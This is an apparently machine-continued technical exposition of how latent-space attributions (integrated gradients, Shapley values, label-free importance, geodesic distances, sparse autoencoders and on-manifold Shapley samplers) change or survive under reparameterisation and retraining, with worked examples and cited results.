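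Integrated gradients satisfies affine scale invariance because the straight path from baseline to input stays straight when coordinates are rescaled and shifted, and the factor $c$ cancels between gradient and displacement. The 2023 paper also proves a converse for path methods that use a single path along which no coordinate reverses direction. Any such method that satisfies affine scale invariance and gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values must be integrated gradients. Rescaling and shifting can always turn the baseline into $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input into $(1,\dots,1)$, so the path must have the same shape for every input.

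All of this assumes that the baseline moves with the coordinates. Suppose a new encoder adds 2 to the first latent in $h = 3z_1 + z_2$, but its users keep zero as their baseline. The input $(1,1)$ becomes $(3,1)$, and zero on the new first axis corresponds to $z_1 = -2$ in the old coordinates. The first latent's score rises from 3 to 9, and the total rises from 4 to 10. Kindermans and colleagues found the same failure when they shifted pixel values. This mistake is easy to make because zero is a natural default for a latent vector, but a change in the total reveals it.

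Shapley values survive a wider range of changes. If the features outside $S$ take their baseline values, the value function is $v(S) = h(z_S; z'_{N\setminus S})$. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley, and *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) identifies it with the Shapley–Shubik method of cost sharing. Each latent takes only two values, so the method evaluates $h$ only at the corners of a box. Rescaling an axis, however unevenly, changes the corners' coordinates but not the output at each corner. Sun and Sundararajan credit Sprumont and Wang with proving this for changes that preserve the order of the values. By the formula above, any one-to-one relabelling of an axis leaves every $v(S)$ the same, even if it doesn't preserve order.

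The function $h = z_1 z_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, separates the two methods. Along the straight line both latents equal $t$, so integrated gradients gives

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 2t\cdot t\,dt = \tfrac23.$$

If a new encoder returns $u = z_2^2$ instead of $z_2$, a one-to-one change for non-negative values, the function becomes $z_1u$. The baseline and input are still $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and both scores are $\int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac12$. The method now accumulates gradients along a different path, because the straight line in the new coordinates is the curve $z_2 = \sqrt{z_1}$ in the old ones. The Shapley values are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in both coordinate systems, because the output is 0 at every corner except $(1,1)$.

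The shift can be larger than from two thirds to a half. If a new latent $v$ satisfies $z_2 = v^5$, the function becomes $z_1v^{10}$, and integrated gradients gives $\tfrac{1}{11}$ to the first latent and $\tfrac{10}{11}$ to the second. The baseline, the input and the output at every point are unchanged.

Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for all inputs and baselines exactly when the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of one-variable functions. A function is multilinear if no term raises a variable to a power above one. The function $z_1u$ has the required form, but $z_1z_2^2$ does not. Someone who runs both methods as a cross-check would therefore see them agree with one encoder and disagree with the other, even though the loan model or image classifier had not changed.

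*The many Shapley values for model explanation* also describes a version that averages over baselines drawn from a distribution. The same axis-by-axis changes leave its scores unchanged, provided the user re-encodes the original baseline cases instead of drawing new ones from a distribution defined in the new latents.

Mixing the latents does not preserve Shapley values because it moves the corners, so the model is evaluated on different hypothetical cases. In the old coordinates of $3z_1 + z_2$, the corner that takes the first latent from the input and the second from the baseline is $(1,0)$, where the output is 3. The corresponding corner in the new coordinates has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, which is the original input, where the output is 4.

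Scores for groups of latents are more robust. If $A$ mixes latents only within a group, the group's total under integrated gradients stays the same, because the cancellation that preserves the overall total also applies within the group. For $3z_1 + z_2 + 5z_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the first two latents together receive 4 and the third receives 5, whether or not the first two are mixed. The sum of a group's individual Shapley values can change if the model is nonlinear. When the earlier example split income into salary and rent, income's total rose from 3 to 4. Treating the group as one player prevents this, since its members are then either all at their input values or all at the baseline. With salary and rent as one player, the scores return to 3 for income and 3 for savings. Group scores give a coarser explanation, and choosing the groups requires knowing which latents the new encoder could have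 mixed.

### Importance scores for the latent vector itself

Sometimes the question is which parts of an input determined its latent vector, as in the photo library that groups similar pictures. Attribution rules need a single number to explain, and an encoder returns many. Crabbé and van der Schaar solve this with what they call label-free importance. For a fixed input $x$, they define

$$g_x(\tilde x) = \langle E(x), E(\tilde x)\rangle,$$

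the inner product between the latent vector of $x$ and that of a varying input $\tilde x$. They then apply an ordinary attribution rule to $g_x$ at $\tilde x = x$ and obtain a score for every pixel or field.

$g_x$ is a sum over latents, each weighted by its value at $x$, so latents that are inactive for this picture contribute nothing and strongly active ones contribute most. The construction works with any rule whose scores are linear in the function, including integrated gradients and SHAP. If the rule is complete, the scores sum to $\lVert E(x)\rVert^2$ minus a baseline term.

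The inner product makes the choice of axes irrelevant. Suppose a new encoder returns $QE(x)$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Such matrices describe rotations, reflections and reorderings. Then

$$\langle QE(x), QE(\tilde x)\rangle = E(x)^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,E(\tilde x) = \langle E(x), E(\tilde x)\rangle.$$

The function $g_x$ is the same as before for every $\tilde x$, so any attribution rule applied to it returns the same input scores. A general rotation does not preserve scores for individual latents, but these scores are for the input features, which the rotation does not change.

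Rescaling the latents by different factors breaks the invariance. Take an encoder that copies its two inputs, $E(x) = (x_1, x_2)$, and explain the input $(1,2)$ with a baseline of zero. Here $g_x(\tilde x) = \tilde x_1 + 2\tilde x_2$, so the scores are 1 and 4. If we multiply the first latent by 10 and let the decoder divide it by 10, the latent vector of $x$ becomes $(10,2)$, the inner product becomes $100\tilde x_1 + 2\tilde x_2$, and the scores become 100 and 4. The ranking has reversed even though the autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly as before. Adding 3 to the first latent of the original encoder also changes the scores, from 1 and 4 to 4 and 4.

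Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the invariance by noting that orthogonal maps are the ones that preserve the geometry of the latent space. That is correct once the geometry is fixed, but a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error does not fix it. The training objective determines whether a retrained encoder differs from the original by a rotation or by a less restricted transformation.

Their experiments also depend on the scale of the latents. They took encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs, replaced the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with a baseline, and measured how far the latent vector moved. Replacing those features moved it much further than replacing random ones, and integrated gradients performed best on all three encoders. The results show that the scores identify features that matter to $E$. However, the movement is measured in latent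 space, so scaling up one latent would change both the scores and the measure used to judge them.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that two methods for explaining a case through similar training examples give the same explanations after the latent space is rotated, because rotations preserve distances. One method finds nearest neighbours in latent space, and the other rebuilds the latent vector as a weighted mixture of training cases. They could not give a general guarantee for methods that estimate how removing a training example would change the autoencoder's loss, because the loss also involves the decoder.

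### When only the direction of the output counts

The length of a network's raw output can be as arbitrary as the unit of a latent. For example, a network that predicts where a person is looking typically outputs a raw vector $r$, and a fixed final step divides it by its length to give a direction, $\pi(r) = r/\lVert r\rVert$. The vectors $r$ and $2r$ therefore give the same prediction. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) calls this final step a decoder, although unlike $G$ it has no learned weights.

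An attribution rule again needs one number, $s(r)$, to explain. Compare two networks, one emitting $r(x)$ and the other $c(x)\,r(x)$, where $c$ is always positive and equals 1 at the explained input. They predict the same direction for every input, but by the product rule

$$\nabla_x s(c\,r) = \nabla_x s(r) + \langle r, \nabla s(r)\rangle\,\nabla c.$$

The extra term vanishes for every choice of $c$ exactly when $\nabla s(r)$ is perpendicular to $r$. Suppose the raw output $r$ is $(2,1)$. If $s$ is the first coordinate, its gradient is $(1,0)$ and the inner product with $r$ is 2, so inputs that only lengthen the vector get nonzero attributions. If $s$ is the angle of the vector, its gradient is $(-1,2)/5$ and the inner product is zero. Classifiers have another form of this freedom, since adding a constant to all the raw class scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

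For integrated gradients, the condition must hold along the whole path. Bin Zaqy and Bent use the function $e^b(\sin a, \cos a)$, in which $a$ sets the direction and $b$ only the length. One method integrates the raw coordinates from $(0,0)$ to $(\pi/2, 1)$, then removes the component along the final length direction. It gives $b$ a score of about −2.56, because the vector pointed in other directions earlier on the path and this step does not remove those contributions. Integrating the gradient of the angle gives $b$ exactly zero.

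One experiment measured the error using images in which one half determined the direction and the other half only the length. The trained networks had a separate branch for each half, and the attributions came from Grad-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal image maps by gradients. When the weights used the size of the raw output's gradient, 72% of the attribution for predictions on a sphere fell on the irrelevant half. Removing the length component reduced that to less than 0.1%. The sphere test used only 30 images, and the separate branches make a large effect more likely. When one network processed both halves, the difference between the two versions of Grad-CAM almost disappeared.

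An explanation can satisfy the condition and still be poor. In a test on photographs of objects, Bin Zaqy and Bent deleted the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels and measured how far the predicted orientation turned on average. The turn was 48.9 degrees with scores for the sum of the raw coordinates, 49.2 with scores for a single number that ignored the arbitrary part of the raw output, and 63.0 with scores that tracked every direction in which the prediction could move. Bin Zaqy and Bent also prove that any smooth single-number summary has blind points, where a small turn of the prediction does not register. The sum of two coordinates has one where the vector points along $(1,1)$, because the sum is then at its maximum for that length.

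### Cosine similarity and whitening

LIME's distance weights, nearest-neighbour explanations and cosine similarities can all depend on angles or distances between latent vectors. If the new latents are $w = Bz$, the inner product of two vectors $u$ and $v$ becomes $u^{\top}B^{\top}Bv$. This equals $u^{\top}v$ for every pair only if $B$ is orthogonal, so cosines generally change too, as they did for KeyDiff's keys.

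In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the next layer's weights. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the average change was 0.05. Cain also compared each example's ten nearest neighbours before and after. In both networks, the two lists had a Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by distinct items) of about 0.72. Cain reads this as a change in 28% of the neighbours, but lists of ten with that overlap share about eight items, so the change is closer to a sixth.

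The effect grows as the inserted matrix stretches directions more unevenly. When the matrix was orthogonal, the cosines did not change. When it stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of examples. Cain chose these matrices, so the figures show how much the geometry can vary without changing the predictions, not how much it varies between training runs.

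As a remedy, Cain proposes whitening, which expresses the vectors in coordinates where every direction has the same variance. For latents with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the whitened latents are $\Sigma^{-1/2}z$. Suppose a second encoder returns $w = Bz$, whose covariance is $\Sigma_w = B\Sigma B^{\top}$. Its whitened latents are $Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}z$, with

$$Q = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}B\,\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad QQ^{\top} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,B\Sigma B^{\top}\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2} = I.$$

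If two encoders differ by an invertible matrix, they differ only by an orthogonal one after whitening. Their cosines, distances and label-free importance scores then agree. In the example with the inflated first latent, whitening would divide out the factor of 10, and both encoders would give the same ranking.

Scores for individual latents still depend on the choice of axes after whitening, because whitening leaves the matrix $Q$ undetermined. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, they are already white, and so are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. For $3z_1 + z_2$ at $(z_1,z_2)=(1,1)$, the scores are still $(3,1)$ for the first pair and $(4,0)$ for the second. Since the variance is the same in every direction, it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

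The whitened coordinates also depend on the data used to estimate $\Sigma$. A bank that estimated $\Sigma$ from last year's applicants and again from this year's could get different distances between the same two people. Whitening also gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 50 times as much as the highest-variance one. If the lowest-variance direction carries mostly noise, that noise counts as much as any other direction in the cosine similarity.

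Whitening corrects only for linear changes. If one encoder returns a quantity and another returns its square, equalising the variances does not make their distances agree. Cain tested one hidden layer at a time in small networks and notes that the normalisation layers and skip connections in larger transformers may restrict which coordinate changes are possible in practice.

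## What training determines about a latent space

Someone who retrains an autoencoder cannot choose how its coordinates will change. Training may produce any latent space that fits the data equally well, so the risk that an attribution will change depends on how those spaces can differ.

A latent space is identifiable if the data and the model class allow only one. Usually they allow many, and the indeterminacy is the set of transformations that convert one into another. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) defines this set for models that draw latents from a prior, pass them through a decoder and add noise. If two such models, with decoders $G_a$ and $G_b$, generate the same distribution of data, the transformation $A$ that connects their latent spaces satisfies $G_b = G_a \circ A^{-1}$, and no amount of data could show which model is right.

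*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that are often both called identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that retraining gives the same latents up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the latents match the real factors behind the data. To survive retraining, an explanation needs only statistical identifiability. For example, the two encoders that merged income and home ownership into "prosperity" agreed with each other, although neither had recovered income.

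### Rotations in a linear model

Factor analysis is the simplest case. Its latents have a standard Gaussian prior, $Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, and its decoder is a matrix, so that $X = FZ + \varepsilon$. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$,

$$FZ = (FQ^{\top})(QZ).$$

The rotated latents $QZ$ are again standard Gaussian, because that distribution has the same density in every direction. The decoder $FQ^{\top}$ therefore fits the data exactly as well as $F$. For example, let the rows of these two matrices stand for income and savings:

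$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad FQ^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt2 & \sqrt2 \\ \sqrt2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Before noise is added, both $F$ and $FQ^{\top}$ give income a variance of 4, savings a variance of 2, and the pair a covariance of 2. The second latent affects only savings under $F$ and only income under $FQ^{\top}$.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the same equation but assumes the latents are independent and not Gaussian. Suppose two latents are spread evenly over a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond, in which an extreme value of one latent forces the other towards zero. The rotated latents are not independent, so ICA's assumptions rule them out. The latents can still be reordered and rescaled. Factor analysis rules out rescaling because its prior fixes each latent's variance at 1.

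Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove more generally that a transformation belongs to the indeterminacy exactly when it turns one permitted prior into another and the permitted decoders can compensate for it. Researchers can therefore reduce the indeterminacy by restricting the prior, the decoder or both.

### Nonlinear decoders and auxiliary information

A neural-network decoder can compensate for much more than a rotation. For example, if two latents are independent standard Gaussians, we can turn each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Each circle centered on the origin turns rigidly, so the transformation preserves areas and the Gaussian density. The new latents are therefore still independent standard Gaussians, but each is a nonlinear mixture of both old ones. A sufficiently flexible decoder can undo the transformation and generate the same data.

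Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999) that requiring the latents to be independent still leaves many solutions when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), extended the argument to methods meant to give each latent one meaning. They proved that for any prior with independent latents, infinitely many transformations mix the latents completely without changing the distribution of the data.

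These results allow any decoder, whereas real training favours some solutions over others. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which VAEs recovered some meaningful factors, and a finding that the standard methods work only when the encoder's output distribution has no correlations between latents. They suspect the successes may be a by-product of this approximation.

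A more explicit remedy is to use auxiliary information. In the identifiable VAE of Khemakhem and colleagues (2020), the prior depends on an observed variable such as a class label or a time segment. The latents must be independent given that variable and follow distributions from a standard family. They are then identifiable up to their order and an invertible transformation of each latent, according to the summary in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026).

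Labels help determine the latent space because a single transformation must fit every labelled group. A swirl around the origin preserves a round Gaussian centred there. If the points for homeowners form a cloud centred elsewhere, the same swirl bends that cloud into a curve, and the model no longer fits.

The need for labels also limits the method. According to *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (2022), the identifiable VAE with a Gaussian prior needs a label with at least $2k$ distinct values for $k$ latents, so ten latents would need at least twenty kinds of applicant. The method also takes the label as an input, so it cannot predict that label. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that fixing the prior for each group before training the decoder also removes the remaining freedom, provided the groups differ enough.

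### Which attributions are guaranteed to survive

Xi and Bloem-Reddy call any calculation on latents a task. A task gives the same answer for every exact fit if its output stays constant under the whole indeterminacy. For an attribution rule $\phi$, with latent vector $z$ and baseline $z'$, the condition is

$$\phi\bigl(f \circ G \circ A^{-1},\, A(z),\, A(z')\bigr) = \phi(f \circ G,\, z,\, z')$$

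for every $A$ in the indeterminacy, after matching any reordered latents. If it holds, scores from exactly fitted models are guaranteed to survive retraining. As before, the baseline must move with the latents, which a zero baseline does under rotation because the origin stays in place.

Together with the transformation rules already derived, this condition gives the following results:

| Quantity | Reordering | Rescaling single latents | Rotation | General nonlinear change |
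|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients for latents | Survives | Survives | Changes | Changes |
| Shapley values for latents, fixed baseline | Survives | Survives | Changes | Changes |
| Label-free importance of input features | Survives | Changes | Survives | Changes |
| Sum of integrated-gradients or Shapley scores | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The right attribution method therefore depends on how the latent space was trained. Label-free importance survives in factor analysis but not in ICA, and the reverse is true of scores for single latents. The identifiable VAE allows each latent to be transformed nonlinearly, which changes integrated gradients but not Shapley values with a fixed baseline. For an unrestricted nonlinear model, only the sum in the last row survives.

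The guarantee runs in one direction. Scores can stay the same without it, for instance because training happens to return similar latents each time.

### Finite data and imperfect training

Real training runs do not meet the conditions of the guarantee. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that identifiability is a property of the limit of infinite data. With finite data and an optimiser that stops early, two runs learn slightly different distributions, so their latent spaces may not be related exactly by any transformation in the indeterminacy.

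Nelson, Fumero and colleagues therefore allow an error. Their latents are nearly identifiable if any two optimal encoders satisfy

$$\lVert E - h \circ E' \rVert \le \epsilon$$

for some simple transformation $h$, where the norm measures the largest discrepancy over the data. For models whose final outputs are identifiable, including many autoencoders, they prove that $h$ can be a rigid motion: a rotation, reflection or shift. The error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$, where $1 + L$ limits how far the decoder locally stretches or shrinks distances. It grows quickly near zero. An $L$ of 0.01 gives a factor of 0.14, and an $L$ of 0.1 gives 0.46.

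They then apply whitening and ICA to the trained latents, which leaves only the latents' order and signs undetermined but introduces a new error term. This would let latent scores survive where a rotation alone would have changed them. But the proof still concerns exact optima, and a small error in the latents can change attributions greatly where the loan model's output rises steeply.

Almost equal predictions do not guarantee almost equal latents either. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that two language models can be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between predicted distributions, and still have dissimilar representations in the layer before the output.

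A model that is not exactly identifiable can still be close to identifiable. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies models of yes/no answers in which each answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of the latents. If the latent distribution is unrestricted, exact identifiability fails for almost every set of weights. Under regularity conditions, however, the remaining ambiguity with $p$ answers is at most $C\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$, where $C$ and $c$ are constants, so it shrinks faster than any power of $1/p$. This measure of ambiguity ignores rotations, so even a large number of answers would not fix the axes. The result also does not cover neural-network decoders in general.

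### Distances that do not depend on the coordinates

Syrota and colleagues avoid choosing axes by identifying relations between points. To measure the length of a curve in latent space, they decode it and measure the resulting curve in data space. The distance between two latent vectors is then the length of the shortest curve connecting them, called a geodesic.

This distance survives every exact refit. If $G_b = G_a \circ A^{-1}$ and $\gamma$ is a curve in the old latent space, then the corresponding new curve is $A(\gamma)$, and

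$$G_b\bigl(A(\gamma(t))\bigr) = G_a(\gamma(t)).$$

Both decode to the same curve, so they have the same length.

The decoder $G(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$ maps one latent to a point on a semicircle. The latents $z = 0, 1, 2$ map to points spaced one unit apart along the arc. If a new encoder returns $w = e^z$, the gaps between the latents become 1.72 and 4.67, but the distances along the arc are still 1.

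Locally, the decoder's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its partial derivatives, gives a pulled-back metric

$$M(z) = J(z)^{\top}J(z).$$

A small latent step $u$ has squared length $u^{\top}M(z)u$. This metric also fixes the angles between curves and the volumes of regions. Syrota and colleagues prove the result under four assumptions about smooth decoders:

- The latent space is compact, which they treat as a technicality.
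- Different latent vectors decode to different points.
- The Jacobian has full column rank, so that no latent direction has zero effect on the decoded output.
- All the permitted decoders cover the same surface in data space.

Ordinary VAEs need not satisfy the second assumption. Identifying straight-line latent distances is harder because it requires the decoded surface to have zero curvature. Curvature is also why no flat map of the Earth preserves every distance on the globe.

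To test the prediction, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different seeds on each of two image datasets and compared distances between the same 100 pairs of test images. For handwritten digits from three classes, they used a two-latent model that met all four assumptions. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they used an ordinary VAE with 64 latents and checked only the Jacobian condition. On both datasets, geodesic distances varied less across models, relative to their mean, than straight-line distances did, though they still varied, as one would expect from inexact training.

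The null hypothesis of the reported significance tests was the claim itself, that geodesic distances vary less, so the p-values of 1.00 mean only that the tests failed to reject it. The t-statistics, −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces, point strongly in the claimed direction, but all 100 pairs in each test came from the same 30 models, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

Pulled-back distances could replace latent distances in LIME's weights or a nearest-neighbour explanation. They can't be used to work out how much credit one latent deserves, because they supply no preferred axes. They also depend on how the user measures distance between inputs. For example, recording income in pence instead of pounds would give it more weight. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data have natural units and that stating the chosen measure makes the analysis more transparent. Each pulled-back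 distance requires its own optimisation, whereas a straight-line distance takes only a subtraction and a norm.

### Counterfactual search with a pulled-back metric

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would alter the model's output, such as a higher income that would have got a loan application approved. Many methods search for this change in a VAE's latent space, using gradient descent on the latent vector $z$ to minimize a loss $\ell$ that is low when the decoded input produces the desired output.

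The search's route depends on the coordinates. Suppose income and savings are the two latents and the gradient is $(1,1)$, so the search changes both equally. If a new encoder divides the income latent by 10, the gradient becomes $(10,1)$. Converted back to the old units, the step is in the direction $(100,1)$, so the search would change almost only income, and the same loan model would lead to different advice.

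Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, multiply the gradient by the inverse of the pulled-back metric. For a linear change $z = Aw$, the metric becomes $A^{\top}MA$, and the new direction is

$$(A^{\top}MA)^{-1}A^{\top}\nabla_z\ell = A^{-1}M^{-1}\nabla_z\ell.$$

Multiplying by $A$ returns the old direction, $M^{-1}\nabla_z\ell$. In the example, if $M$ was the identity matrix in the old latents, the corrected step is again $(1,1)$. Pegios and colleagues also include the decoder's uncertainty in the metric, so that moving away from the training data counts as a longer distance.

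They state that the search follows the same route for any latent representation that generates the same data. Their algorithm achieves this only approximately, because it divides each step by its ordinary length in latent coordinates. Changing the representation preserves the direction of each step but not its size, so two searches stopped after 100 steps can end at different points on the same route.

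The experiments measured how realistic the counterfactuals were and did not test the invariance by retraining the VAE. On the Adult census data, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, ordinary search ended an average of 0.33 from the nearest training record after 100 steps without extra constraints, compared with 0.06 for search with the pulled-back metric. The share of successful counterfactuals fell from 99% to 96%. On a credit dataset, the distance fell only from 0.026 to 0.021, and the success rate dropped from 100% to 92%.

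A variant measures distance in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of among the input fields. This makes the search sensitive to the classifier, but it also makes it depend on coordinates again. The geometry of a hidden layer can change without affecting any prediction, as Cain's inserted matrices showed.

### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have many more latents than the activations have dimensions, which creates another kind of freedom. Their decoders are matrices, called dictionaries, whose columns are the directions that the latents represent. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data satisfy

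$$\lVert E(x) - \Pi E'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z, \qquad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D,$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the dictionaries and $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. Both the dictionaries and the latent values must match. If they matched exactly, activation times gradient would return the same scores after reordering.

A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable attributions, because an encoder can sometimes write the same activation using different latents. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,2)/\sqrt5$. An encoder can write the activation $(3,3)$ as 3 times each of the first two, or as $\sqrt5$ times each of the last two. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly with two latents, but they have no active latent in common. An attribution would give all its credit to whichever pair the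 encoder used. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello use a construction of this kind to prove that some dictionaries do not determine which latents are active.

They blame three properties of standard SAEs and change each one:

- **Latents cannot be negative.** An SAE may then need two latents for opposite directions. The remedy keeps the largest activations by absolute size and allows them to be negative.
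- **Directions can overlap too much.** A penalty during training pushes the directions of latents that are likely to interact towards right angles.
- **The encoder is nearly linear.** It may be too simple to find the best sparse description, so they replace it with an encoder that refines its answer over five steps.

They prove that, given these properties and enough variety in the data, two SAEs with low reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionaries and latent values. After the paper was accepted, they found an error while checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. One assumption about the variety of the data was too weak, and the revised proof uses a stronger one.

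The experiments used SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, trained from different seeds. The synthetic data came from a known dictionary, and the real activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The table gives the overlap between the active latents of two runs after matching, where 1 means identical sets. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| SAE | Synthetic, independent directions | Synthetic, clustered directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
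|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The full remedy almost solved the synthetic problem, but on both real models it gave worse overlap than the standard SAE. It had the lowest reconstruction error on those models, so better reconstruction did not make the latents more repeatable. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that optimisation is the main obstacle, though they think the SAEs may also be too small. The theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero, and the error was 0.001 on the independent synthetic directions but 0.148 on Pythia. None of these experiments measured attributions.

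### Edits outside the observed activations

Observed activations and outputs alone would not determine an attribution, even if the SAE were perfectly repeatable. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves this for the first-order effect of an edit, such as adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations. The missing information concerns the explained model's response, written $F(a)$ for an activation vector $a$.

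Suppose every observed activation has a second coordinate of zero and the output always equals the first coordinate. The functions $F(a) = a_1$ and $F(a) = a_1 + 100a_2$ fit these observations equally well. Raising $a_2$ by 1 changes the first function's output by 0 and the second's by 100.

In general, let $V$ be the span of the differences between observed activations, and let $\zeta$ be a vector perpendicular to $V$. For any observed activation $a_0$, the function

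$$F_{\zeta}(a) = F(a) + \zeta^{\top}(a - a_0)$$

has the same outputs as $F$ on all the observations. But it changes the attribution of an edit with average $\bar u$ by $\bar u^{\top}\zeta$. If $\bar u$ leaves $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ produces any attribution at all, positive or negative. Correlations, probes and rank tests cannot settle the matter, because they take the same values under both functions. The proof assumes that the researcher cannot rule out the added linear term. Prior knowledge that the model's slopes are small could narrow the range.

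In the paper's evaluation of four pairs of language models and SAEs, almost all of a steering edit typically lay outside the observed span. This is partly because the evaluation compared at most eleven prompts at a time, so it could observe at most ten independent directions, and a larger sample could cover more.

The model's gradients remove the ambiguity because they measure the slope in every direction at the observed activations. When the researchers switched off single latents, gradients correctly predicted the sign of the change in output in 91% to 97% of cases with a non-zero effect, depending on the model. Linear probes fitted to the observed activations were correct in 17% to 35% of cases. The probes read only the final token and often predicted no change for latents active elsewhere, which counted as an error.

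## Shapley values computed with a learned sampler

A learned sampler may have its own latent space, but the Shapley values score the original input features. Changing the latent coordinates therefore doesn't affect these scores if the sampler still generates the same cases with the same probabilities. Replacing the sampler changes them only if the new one has learned different relationships between feature values.

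### Where the sampler enters

The sampler enters through the value function $v(S)$. Given the applicant's known values, $x_S$, it draws $K$ sets of values for the remaining features, $\bar S$, and $v(S)$ is the average output over the completed files:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr), \qquad x^{(k)}_{\bar S} \sim q(\,\cdot \mid x_S).$$

Here $q$ is the sampler's distribution. For a form with ten fields, there are 1,022 ways to know some fields but not others, and the sampler must be able to fill in the missing fields in every case.

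If the completions depend on the known values, the results are conditional Shapley values, also called on-manifold. The data manifold is the region of input space where realistic cases lie. If the method instead copies the missing values from randomly chosen past cases, regardless of the known values, the results are marginal Shapley values, also called off-manifold or interventional.

Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, where both features are standard normal, and explain the input $(1,1)$. A sampler that has learned a correlation of $\rho$ fills in an average of $\rho$ for $x_1$ when it knows that $x_2 = 1$. The four values are

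$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=\rho,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1,$$

and averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-\rho)\bigr] = 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(\rho-0)+(1-1)\bigr] = \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

A sampler that has learned no correlation gives scores of $(1, 0)$, while one that has learned a correlation of 0.8 gives $(0.6, 0.4)$. The explained model is the same in both cases, and both pairs of scores sum to 1. If $x_2$ is savings, the second explanation attributes 0.4 of the output to savings, even though the model doesn't use savings.

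### Two ways to learn the missing values

Past cases alone seldom provide enough completions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Few or no other people in the data will have exactly that height, so the average may be based on a single prediction. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) proposes two learned alternatives.

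**The masked VAE** adds a second encoder to an ordinary VAE. The ordinary encoder $q(z \mid x)$ sees the complete file. The masked encoder $r(z \mid x_S)$ sees only the known fields, with a special value of −1 in place of the others. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

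The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second makes the masked encoder's latents match the full encoder's, and the third keeps the latents close to the prior. To complete a file, the method feeds the known fields to the masked encoder, draws a latent vector and decodes it. It then runs $f$ on the decoded file and averages the outputs over many draws.

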